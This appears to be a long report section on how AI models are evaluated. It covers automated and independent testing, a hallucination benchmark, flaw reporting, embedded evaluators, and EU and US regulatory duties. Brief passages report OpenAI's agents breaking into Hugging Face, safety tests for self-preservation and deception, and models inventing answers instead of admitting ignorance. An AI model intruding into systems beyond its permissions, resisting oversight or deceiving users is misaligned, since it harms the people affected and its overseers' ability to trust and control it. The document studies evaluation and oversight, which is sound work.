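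*CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) automates the whole evaluation. One AI model writes test questions from a description of the task, other models answer them, and models from different companies grade the answers. The system gives more weight to questions that distinguish between the models and to graders that agree with the rest of the panel. On science questions with known answers, its scores correlated with correctness at 0.86. Across four new fields, three different models came first, so choosing the top model from a single leaderboard would have been wrong in at least two of them.

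Science questions are easy to mark, however, and the method cannot detect a mistake that all the graders share, because it treats agreement as a sign of reliability. Invented cases are also likely to be tidier than real ones. A model asked to write sample letters to an insurer may not produce one in which a customer encloses a complaint with a change-of-address form. A small deployer could use CoEval to shortlist models, then label a few dozen real letters to choose among them.

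### Whether small deployers can do this

A company with five employees can test a model for a task like sorting letters. If two clerks each label 400 letters at a minute per letter, they need about 13 hours in total. Even 20 random letters have an 88% chance of including at least one example of a failure that affects a tenth of the post. Manheim's *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* argues that imperfect tests still provide information and that the first data point is the most valuable. But 20 letters can't rule out much, because a failure that affects one letter in a hundred would probably not appear among them.

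The objection is much stronger where only specialists can label the cases or where the worst errors are rare. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed needed months to collect and label their data. A small clinic can't do that, and an AI grader not checked against doctors is no substitute. The clinic can still limit the damage from errors it hasn't measured, for example by having a doctor approve everything the model writes. Larger organisations do this too. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took no more than ten steps before a person intervened.

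### When the deployer's own users surprise it

Deployers also face uses they did not foresee. Once the insurer's staff trust the model to sort letters, some may start asking it whether a claim is valid, which the tests did not cover. The findings on trust that spreads between unrelated tasks suggest that this is more likely when the sorting goes well.

The insurer can prevent unforeseen uses by building a product that accepts a scanned letter and returns only the name of a team. A company that gives customers or employees an open chat window cannot do this, so it is in much the same position as the developer, though with fewer users and a narrower range of questions. It can sample its conversations, look for requests that fit none of its test categories and add them to the test. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in several industries used a similar routine. They began with a small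 set of questions and approved answers, collected what users asked, and had experts review the additions. However, some users will already have acted on the model's answers by the time a new use appears in the sample.

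## What independent testers add

Developers and deployers test a model using what their own staff know about how people will use it, and they usually want it to pass. Independent testers, who neither built the model nor sell it, can find uses and failures that the companies have missed. How many they find depends on what they know and how much the developer lets them see.

### Who tests from outside

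Some firms and institutes rerun existing benchmarks or design new ones. Artificial Analysis (2026), which does both, reported results in September 2026 from its own test of office work, AA-Briefcase, and from Surge AI's GDP.pdf, in which models answer questions about 100 professional documents. GPT-6 Astra scored highest on GDP.pdf, which gives credit only when an answer meets every criterion, with 33.2%. A firm that gives every company's model the same questions can show where one of them falls behind, but it usually has to wait until the model is on sale.

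Government institutes can get models earlier. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute an early version of a model on September 22, 2025. The institute tested it for signs of misalignment, such as attempts at self-preservation, and removed parts of the test scenarios to see which parts the behaviour depended on. Such testing concentrates on serious dangers and does not cover most ordinary uses. The forum post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* quotes the UK institute as saying that its evaluations are "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety".

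Specialist evaluators such as Apollo Research and METR, which look for deception and dangerous abilities, also test models before release. Until recently they often got only the final version, shortly before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late to catch problems that arise during development or while the company uses the model internally. A test of the finished model also can't show whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs.

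Academics usually have less access, but they can choose their own questions, and universities employ experts in fields that AI companies rarely hire from. Academics can also test new models on WildChat's public conversations without needing any company's records. Members of the public have the least access, but they try the model on their own problems, which professional testers may never have thought of.

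Developers can get some of this outside knowledge before launch. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes three arrangements: outside organisations run their own tests of major risks, reviewers assess OpenAI's methods, and subject experts try the model on real tasks from their field. The experts are probably the most useful for finding unforeseen uses because they bring their own tasks.

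### Testers who think of other uses

Suppose people will use a new model for 20 different things, and the developer's tests cover eight of them, including coding and contract drafting. A second team of software engineers also tests eight uses, but the developer has already covered seven of those, so the team raises the total from eight to nine. A group of nurses and social workers has time to test only five uses. The developer has already covered two of them, but the other three are new and include rewriting a hospital letter for a patient with poor eyesight and filling in a benefits form. This group would raise the developer's total from eight to eleven, although it tested fewer uses than the engineers.

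A large overlap can also give a developer false confidence. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. A developer can estimate the number of uses the same way, by multiplying the lengths of two lists and dividing by the number of uses on both. With the nurses and social workers, this gives 8 × 5 / 2 = 20, which is correct. With the engineers, it gives 8 × 8 / 7, or about nine, so the developer might conclude that the two teams had found every use. The calculation assumes that each team chose its uses independently, but people with the same training tend to think of the same ones.

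Repeating a test is still useful for checking a result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists confirming developers' safety claims and supplementing their expertise as separate benefits of outside assessment. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports Anthropic's comment that no single team can explore every useful idea for such tests. A rival laboratory will have some different ideas, but it resembles the second team of engineers more than the nurses.

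### Less reason to choose flattering tests

A developer can give a misleading picture of its model by publishing only its best result, even if that result is real. Suppose the model's scores on ten equally sound tests would follow a bell curve with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 5. If the developer runs all ten tests and advertises the highest score, that score will average about 78. An outside tester who picks one of the ten before seeing any results will report 70 on average. A customer with an unusual use and no better evidence than the developer's score would expect too much of the model.

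The choice of what to measure can also make a model look better than it is. In Curi (2026), *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, complains that many evaluations measure only performance and leave out, for example, how often a model introduces security holes into software or how much its responses vary.

Independent testers also have incentives that can bias their results. A shocking failure attracts more attention than a routine success, and a tester who hopes for more work from the developer may prefer a favorable result. Testers can reduce both problems by choosing and publishing their methods before they see the scores.

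### AA-Omniscience

Most benchmarks give a model no credit for admitting that it doesn't know, which encourages guessing. Artificial Analysis built AA-Omniscience to measure how often models guess instead of admitting ignorance (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The test has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An AI agent wrote them from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous questions. The model under test has no search tool and is told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

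A second model grades the answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain, the grader marks the question as not attempted. The hallucination rate is then

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model failed to answer correctly. The rest are questions it answered partially or said it did not know.

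Suppose two models each answer 40 of 100 questions correctly. The first gets 54 of the other 60 wrong and admits ignorance on six, so its hallucination rate is 90%. The second gets six wrong and admits ignorance on 54, so its rate is 10%. The test's main score, the Omniscience Index, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, which gives −14 for the first model and 34 for the second.

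Real models showed a similar pattern when the test came out in November 2025. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus had a slightly lower accuracy, 36%, but came first on the index because it gave fewer wrong answers. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero.

Artificial Analysis reported the following rates for leading models a year later, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). The last two columns apply each rate to a hypothetical model that answered 50 of 100 questions correctly and gave no partially correct answers.

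| Model | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 29.5 | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 25 | 33% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 5.5 | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 2 | 4% |

The rate can change a lot from one model to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the improvement had not reduced its accuracy. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse, at 59%.

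These differences matter for unforeseen uses because the developer can't know whether the model has the facts such a use requires, but can find out what the model tends to do without them. Suppose a violin restorer asks which varnish an obscure maker used in 1890, and the model doesn't know. The restorer can consult a museum if the model admits this, but may ruin the violin by relying on an invented answer.

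The developer has to assume that a model which admits ignorance on these 42 topics would also do so on a 43rd. Artificial Analysis could test this by predicting how often a model admits ignorance on each topic from its rates on the other 41. Others would struggle to, because only 600 of the questions are public, about 14 per topic, and Jackson and colleagues warn that this is too few for reliable results by topic. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health, which is some reason to doubt the assumption. But the index combines knowledge with guessing, so these results don't show how much the tendency to guess varied between fields.

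A low rate means little by itself, since a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. The test also uses only short answers in English, and it tells models to admit ignorance, which real users seldom do. Google's models have the two lowest rates in the table, and the grader at launch was also a Google model. Bias towards Google's models probably explains little of the gap, because the grader only compares short answers with a key. Jackson and colleagues chose this grader because it agreed with human graders better than the alternatives they tried.

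### Flaw reports from users

Suppose a carer asks a chat assistant to turn a hospital's list of medicines into a weekly timetable, and it merges two drugs with similar names. The carer has found a failure in a use that perhaps no tester had considered. Other people benefit only if the carer tells someone who can fix it, and an engineer couldn't identify the fault from a complaint that "it got the tablets wrong".

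A useful flaw report would include the product's name, the date, and the model version if the carer knows it. It would also include the exact request and answer, with private details removed, and what the answer should have been. It should cover who could be harmed and how often the mistake recurred when the carer tried again. An engineer could then reproduce the failure and check whether later versions still have it.

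The carer may not know where to send the report. The deployer has to fix the app's instructions if they caused the mistake, but the developer has to act if the model confuses the drugs in every product. Other developers' models may have the same flaw because they were trained on similar text or began as copies of the same downloadable model. For example, most of the models tested for *Humanity's First Exam* failed the same spatial reasoning question.

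When a security flaw affects several software suppliers, coordination centres pass the report to all of them, and the suppliers normally get time to repair the flaw before the details become public. A similar centre for AI could run the carer's request on other companies' models and alert the developers of those that fail, so the carer would not have to identify and contact every company.

In September 2026, according to Curi, OpenAI offered a voluntary framework for reporting incidents publicly, after identifying six new incidents. Outside auditors would help with complex cases. But companies would be reporting on their own models, and users would still need a public channel where, for example, the carer could send the timetable. Henry Papadatos, who directs SaferAI, welcomed what companies were doing but said that relying on their goodwill was not enough.

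People who deliberately look for flaws can have trouble accessing models. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, which reviews the policies of seven large AI companies, points out that researchers need accounts that the companies can restrict. Researchers who might lose access for testing a model have a reason not to test it, or not to report what they find.

Flaw reports also don't show how common a failure is. Suppose a developer receives 40 reports about recipes and four about medicine timetables. If users made a million recipe requests and a thousand timetable requests, timetables drew 100 times as many reports per request. Even that comparison could be misleading, since people may be more likely to report a dangerous mistake than a bad recipe. The developer should use the reports to identify the problem, then measure how often it occurs by testing the model on a few hundred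 medicine lists.

### The 2026 dispute over access

Outside testers had long depended on the access companies chose to give them. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes how testers get little time and need to stay on the companies' "good side". The issue drew more attention after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Anthropic promised to embed evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" to its systems. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about their release and speak directly to staff.

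OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors in November, but critics said the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said the assessors had narrow assignments and no access to the company's internal messages. Only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo Research, one of the four, said its staff would have to involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacted them but was not on an approved list.

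OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and publish their findings after the company removes confidential information. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called the original promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was milder and welcomed the choice of assessors and their planned work, but agreed that the access did not match the pledge.

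The restrictions on talking to staff could cause assessors to miss unforeseen uses. Von Arx said that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Someone in customer support, for instance, may know that people have started using the model to interpret blood tests, even if nobody has told the evaluation team. An assessor who can speak only to approved researchers is less likely to hear about it.

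Access does not guarantee good evidence, however. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure results are useful once companies have let evaluators in. An evaluator could read every internal document and still run a test that resembles none of the uses people care about. Evaluators also need some privacy from the company, because a developer that sees the test questions could train its model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people can't fully trust an evaluation without such privacy. Anthropic says it lets outside evaluators use its models under settings that prevent it from storing the content of their tests.

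### Payment and independence

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses and governments use AI. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code. Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither was available yet.

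On the day of the announcement, more than 100 people signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI. The letter says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company they assess. Accenture appears to fail that condition. But its business also makes it useful for finding unforeseen uses, because its consultants see how banks, hospitals and government departments use models. Anthropic cites this experience as a reason for the partnership. A developer could get some of the same knowledge with less conflict of interest by having Accenture suggest uses and a separate organisation run the tests.

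In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of the forum's twelve members share donors and board members with one another, and that staff move between them and the AI companies. In a follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman objects that the forum's independence standard doesn't cover recent employment or pending job offers, and that it can't address evaluators' hope of future access. An evaluator who expects to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if no payment depends on the result.

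Some outside testers have close ties to AI companies. Curi reports that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Curi also reports that an Anthropic employee left to join METR. METR replied that it takes no money from the leading AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Others in the field say it has always been small and that former employees of AI companies are well qualified to test models.

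These ties are a reason to check the evaluators' work, but they don't show that it was biased. In November, METR published findings on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research. NPR says the report raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds its own successors. An evaluator trying to please developers probably wouldn't have published that. But this is only one case, and outsiders can't see which tests an evaluator decided not to run.

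Evaluators with similar backgrounds, like the two teams of engineers, may overlook the same uses even if they are honest. The forum's letter partly addresses this by asking companies to embed several organisations with different expertise and to let them publish their disagreements. For unforeseen uses, it would help if some of that expertise came from outside AI.

Even with better funding and access, independent testers would still be limited by their methods. Some evaluators caution that the science lags behind what the public is asking for (Huo and Inskeep, 2026, *AI assessors says current science hasn't caught up to the safety measures people want*). Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for testing them. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objects that current arrangements make outsiders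 prove that a model is dangerous instead of making developers prove that it is safe.

### Private deployments and later uses

Most people encounter AI through businesses that deploy it, such as banks, social media platforms and news organisations, as Miriam Vogel of EqualAI told Axios. Independent testers can rarely see inside these products. A bank's assistant may combine a well-known model with private instructions, customer records and software that no outsider has used. Artificial Analysis can measure how often the model guesses on factual questions, but not whether the assistant invents a repayment date after reading a customer's file.

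A deployer can hire one of the many companies that evaluate AI for clients, such as Booz Allen, to test its product. The results usually belong to the client, so if a tester finds that one bank's assistant misreads joint accounts, another bank with the same model may never hear about it. Flaw reports could spread such knowledge, but customers can report only the failures they notice. Someone whose loan application the assistant misread may not know that a model was involved.

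Outsiders can test a downloadable model without the developer's permission, and can study it in more detail than a hosted service would allow. But their results apply only to the version they tested, not to private copies that others have fine-tuned.

All testers are limited to the uses they know about at the time. An institute that tests a model in the week before launch can't study a use that begins six months later. Independent testers can return to the model after release, but they face the same limit each time.

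## How duties and information are divided between developers, deployers and testers

When a bank's AI assistant misreads joint accounts, there may be no single organisation that knows enough to fix it. The developer can retrain the model but may not know that any bank uses it to read account files, and the bank, which knows what the files contain, can't change the model. The developer may also expect its customers to check their own products, while the bank may assume that a company that publishes dozens of benchmark scores has already tested something as ordinary as an account with two holders.

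Developers and deployers often work together on a system built for one job, which makes it easier to divide duties and share information. With a general-purpose model, they may never speak. Raman, Shen and colleagues, in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, warn that if outsiders can't see which deployers use which model, developers and deployers can blame each other for a failure while nobody fixes it.

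### What each side needs from the other

The table shows what the developer and the bank could usefully tell each other, with invented details.

| Information | From | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tested abilities | Developer | The model correctly answers 97% of questions about bank statements |
| Test conditions | Developer | Typed statements in English, up to ten pages, one try each |
| Known weaknesses | Developer | It sometimes confuses people with similar names |
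| Untested areas | Developer | Documents about more than one person |
| Notice of changes | Developer | A new version will replace this one on March 1 |
| The use | Bank | The assistant answers customers' questions from their account files |
| Failures | Bank | It gave one joint holder's debt to the other |
| Results | Bank | 14 wrong answers on 200 joint accounts, one on 200 single accounts |

A developer can't name the uses it hasn't foreseen, but it can describe the limits of its tests, such as the languages, the length of the documents and the number of people in them. If every test document involved only one person, a bank using the model can see that joint accounts fall outside those limits, even if the developer never thought about them.

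The bank should report its successes along with its failures, because fourteen wrong answers could be a good or a bad result depending on how many accounts the bank tried. Notice of a change is only useful if it comes early enough for the bank to run its own cases on the new version while the old one is still available.

### How one failure can become a new test

Suppose a customer complains that the assistant told her she owed her husband's debt. The bank tests the assistant on 200 joint accounts and gets the 14 wrong answers in the table. Its staff then paste the right page of each file into the prompt. The errors remain, so the document search is probably not at fault. The staff replace the names and figures with invented ones, check that the model still fails, and send the files to the developer with the assistant's instructions and the model version.

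The developer will learn more by changing one thing at a time in these 14 files than by adding them to its tests as they are, which would show only whether the model can read this bank's joint accounts. If the errors continue when the developer replaces the account with a lease for two tenants, but stop when each person has a separate page, the model probably misreads documents that give two people the same role. The developer can then write a few hundred such documents, including school forms with two parents and hospital records for twins. The new test may then cover the model's use at a school that the developer has never heard of.

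After repairing the model, the developer should test it on documents kept out of training and tell every deployer what was wrong. The bank then runs its own accounts through the model again, including single accounts, in case the repair has broken something else.

This chain can break at almost any point. The customer may not notice the mistake. The bank may fix the problem by adding a line to its instructions and tell nobody, since a proper report takes days and mostly benefits other companies, including rival banks. If the bank bought the assistant from a software firm, that firm may not pass the report on. The developer may be unable to reproduce the failure because the bank keeps its instructions confidential. Or it may train the model on the 14 files and wrongly conclude that it has solved the problem. Even if the repair works, the developer may release it in a routine update without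 explanation, so a second bank never learns that it should recheck last year's answers.

Contracts can prevent some of these breaks by naming a contact at each company and setting a deadline for replies. A coordination centre for flaw reports could also accept cases from banks, with identifying details removed.

### What the EU AI Act requires of developers

The EU's AI Act makes part of this exchange compulsory, mainly from the developer to companies that build on its model. The Act calls the developer the model's "provider", a company that builds a system on the model a "downstream provider", and an organisation that uses a system a "deployer". A bank that builds its own assistant on a model is therefore both a downstream provider and a deployer, while a bank that buys a finished assistant is normally only a deployer.

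*Article 53*, in the European Commission's text, requires developers to give downstream providers documentation that enables a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations". Developers must also keep a separate file for the authorities that includes the model's evaluation results. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the downstream documentation. The list includes the model's intended tasks, the acceptable use policies and information about the training and test data, but not evaluation results or known weaknesses. A developer that hid a serious weakness might still breach the general duty to explain limitations, but a downstream provider such as a bank could not point to a specific item on the list that required the developer to disclose it.

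The EU's voluntary Code of Practice goes further. According to AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), companies that sign it agree to keep their documentation up to date and to answer downstream providers' requests for necessary further information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. The bank could ask whether anyone has tested the model on documents about two people, which would also tell the developer about the use. But this commitment covers only information, so a developer that has never run such a test can say so without having to run one. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless their models pose systemic risk.

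Systemic risk is, roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The European Commission presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, 100 times the usual threshold for a general-purpose model. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) additionally requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to keep the model secure.

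The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the part of the Code that covers these models, addresses unforeseen uses and behaviour more directly than the Act does. Signatories must run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour and monitor the model after release, for example by collecting users' feedback or searching public forums for patterns of use. In their report to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, they must explain how they assume people will use the model and what could invalidate their case for releasing it. Those assumptions would help deployers too, but deployers will see them only if the developer shares them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers must go through the Code's risk process before a significant update as well as before the first release.

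The Code also requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning if available, and the version with the fewest safety restrictions. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that signatories must have outsiders evaluate the model unless it is similarly safe to one that already complies or they can't find a qualified evaluator. These requirements concern systemic risk. Confusion over joint accounts is unlikely to qualify, so the bank remains largely responsible for finding it.

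The developers' duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. The requests covered outside evaluations and monitoring after release, among other things (Heaton (2026), *The AI Act questions you can now ask your supplier*).

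Information still reaches the authorities unevenly. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2026) describes how downstream providers can now complain that a developer has broken the Act's rules, for instance by withholding documentation. The channel is not meant for reporting faults such as a model confusing two account holders.

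### When a deployer changes the purpose

Some unforeseen uses move the main legal responsibility from the supplier to the deployer. The Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, which include software that sorts job applications and some credit-scoring systems, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Suppose the bank's personnel department sets up a general office assistant to rank applicants. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 25*, an organisation becomes a system's provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The bank would then replace the company that supplied the assistant as the provider of that particular system.

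The supplier must still help the new provider, and amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, specify that this help includes technical documentation, an explanation of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A new use triggers this duty, which is close to the exchange the bank needed for its joint accounts. If the bank instead builds a high-risk system directly on someone else's model, it must have a written agreement with the model's supplier about information, access and assistance, even if the model is an open-source general-purpose model.

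For now, these provisions give the bank little practical help. The amending law, which the law firm Cooley identifies as Regulation 2026/1744, also extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives December 2, 2027, as the new date for the category that includes recruitment, and 高 gives August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the amendments did not roll back anything already in force, so model developers' duties still apply. Enforcement against high-risk systems will also depend heavily on national authorities, and 高 reports that only eight member states had given the Commission their contact points by March 2026.

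It can also be hard to tell when a purpose has changed. A supplier that advertises an assistant for "any office task" has arguably included ranking job applicants in its intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) acknowledges that the intended purpose of general-purpose systems can be hard to discern.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not settle who is responsible for a model after someone has fine-tuned it. The Commission's non-binding guidelines treat the modifier as a model provider only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, and even then limit its duties to the modification. A bank that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand letters will use a tiny fraction of that, so the guidelines would not treat it as a provider. But even a little extra training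 can make the developer's test results a poor guide to how the modified model performs.

### Limits on use

Developers can reduce what they have to test by ruling out some uses. For example, a letter-sorting product can be restricted to returning the name of a team. A properly enforced list of permitted uses excludes every use the developer failed to foresee, but it also excludes most of what customers want from a general-purpose model.

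Most general services instead list what users may not do. Such a list can't include a use that nobody has thought of, and listing a use doesn't stop it. Suppose a service gets 10 million requests a day, and 2% of them, or 200,000, are questions about doses of medicine, which it forbids. If the ban appears only in the terms of service and half the people who would ask ignore it, the model will still get 100,000 of these questions a day, and the developer may have dropped them from its tests. A filter that catches 95% of the 200,000 would still let 10,000 through, so the developer should test both the filter and the model's answers to questions that get past it.

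If people can download the model, the developer can write restrictions into the licence but can't filter what they do with private copies.

The Act gives suppliers a reason to state limits even if customers ignore them. Under Article 25, a supplier that has clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one does not have to hand over documentation or help the new provider. The bank that ranks applicants anyway would have a provider's duties without knowing what the supplier knows about the system's weaknesses. The exemption is fair to a supplier that designed its product for something else, but it lets the supplier withhold information just when a customer has gone beyond what the supplier tested.

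The Code does more to address whether limits work. Its examples of monitoring include collecting information about breaches of use restrictions and any resulting incidents. It also suggests giving access to vetted users first and widening it as evidence comes in. Such a limit is easier to enforce, and the developer can learn about new uses from a small group before millions of people adopt them.

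### American rules

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's scheme. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. However, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1.

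State laws impose the firmer ongoing duties. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) compares three of these laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the audit requirement.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
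| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

Developers owe these duties to the public, the authorities and auditors. None of the duties in the table requires developers to give deployers documentation like that in Article 53, so an American bank will generally depend on its contract for this information. The authorities would learn of an unforeseen use mainly after it had caused a serious incident.

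Illinois is the first state to require such audits. An auditor who only compares a developer's conduct with its published framework could confirm that the developer ran every test it promised and still learn nothing about uses missing from the framework. Picking 50 reports from deployers and checking what the developer did with each would be more useful, because it could show whether a failure like the bank's ever leads to a new test.

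An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have imposed a broader duty by requiring developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. Wang and colleagues object that this assessment, too, would have judged the model apart from its use.

### Who should bear the main duties

Wang and colleagues generally prefer to regulate what people use AI for and what happens as a result. They argue that rules for models have to rely on shared technical features, such as the computing power used in training, because uses as different as writing a children's story and deciding on a loan have little else in common. Such rules can miss a small model that is harmful and burden a large one that is harmless. They also encourage evasion. After the EU regulated crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to causing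 random mutations with chemicals and radiation, which may be as risky or riskier.

A major advantage of regulating uses is that the rules can cover uses of AI that nobody foresaw. A law against discriminatory lending applies to a bank whatever software it runs, so legislators don't have to predict that someone will ask a chat assistant to judge loan applications. But many uses have no such law or regulator. For example, people who asked GPT-4o for personal advice in April 2025 were not dealing with a bank or clinic that had tested it for that purpose.

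Liability for harm is also hard to assign. Wang and colleagues explain that the law usually limits liability to harm someone could have foreseen, which is why telephone makers aren't liable for crimes that people plan by phone. A developer may argue that it couldn't have foreseen a particular use. Courts have ways to divide blame between the maker of a part and the maker of the finished product, but these depend on being able to tell the part from the product. After a deployer has fine-tuned a model, working out whose change caused the failure may take long and costly litigation.

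Wang and colleagues would still hold developers to rules about the technology itself if rules about its uses are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and due to that technology, and the benefits outweigh the costs. Their main example is help with biological weapons, because waiting for the harm could be disastrous. They also want regulators to examine every step that leads to harm. For instance, controls on dangerous biological materials can stop an attacker regardless of which model gave the instructions.

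One argument for putting more duties on developers is that deployers can't fix a hosted model themselves. Twenty banks can each write instructions to work around the joint-account problem, but only the developer can correct the model. The developer may also be the only party that can see the same failure occurring at all 20 banks. Some American legislators would go further than documentation and testing. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), a draft federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

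Failures that repeat across deployments can also do harm that no single deployer's test would reveal. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, a good applicant who applies to all five has a one in 100,000 chance of being rejected by all of them. If all five use the same model and it makes the same mistakes each time, the chance is one in ten. Each employer would measure the same 10% error rate in both cases. Raman and colleagues raise this concern about jobs, education and housing, where a single flaw could affect many decisions about the same person.

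Their proposal, presented at a 2025 AI ethics conference, asks what fairness duties make sense for companies that can only partly foresee how their models will be used. They reject a fixed target for every model, such as requiring each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's, because fairness depends on the use. For example, removing all racist language from a model could make it worse at the socially valuable task of finding old property deeds that barred people from buying homes because of their race.

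They would instead require suppliers to disclose which deployers use their models and in what fields, and to fund research into how biases pass from a model into systems built on it. Deployers would disclose their uses, what they do with users' histories and, with safeguards, which social groups their users belong to. They would also run several kinds of evaluation before and after release, using real and invented data and both internal and external evaluators. Incident reports could lead to repairs, but Raman and colleagues warn that people often don't notice small, systematic differences, such as worse answers for users with certain names, so finding them takes a deliberate audit.

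These duties suit unforeseen uses because a company can meet them without knowing the uses in advance. But meeting them doesn't guarantee a good result. A supplier could disclose that 300 banks use its model and still test nothing on joint accounts. Disclosing records of users' ethnicity or immigration status could also help a hostile government find those users, and heavy paperwork could favour the largest companies. Raman and colleagues would therefore restrict some of the data to auditors and public agencies, and base the scope of the rules on the severity and scale of the harm, who bears it and whether people can avoid the system, instead of on computing power alone.
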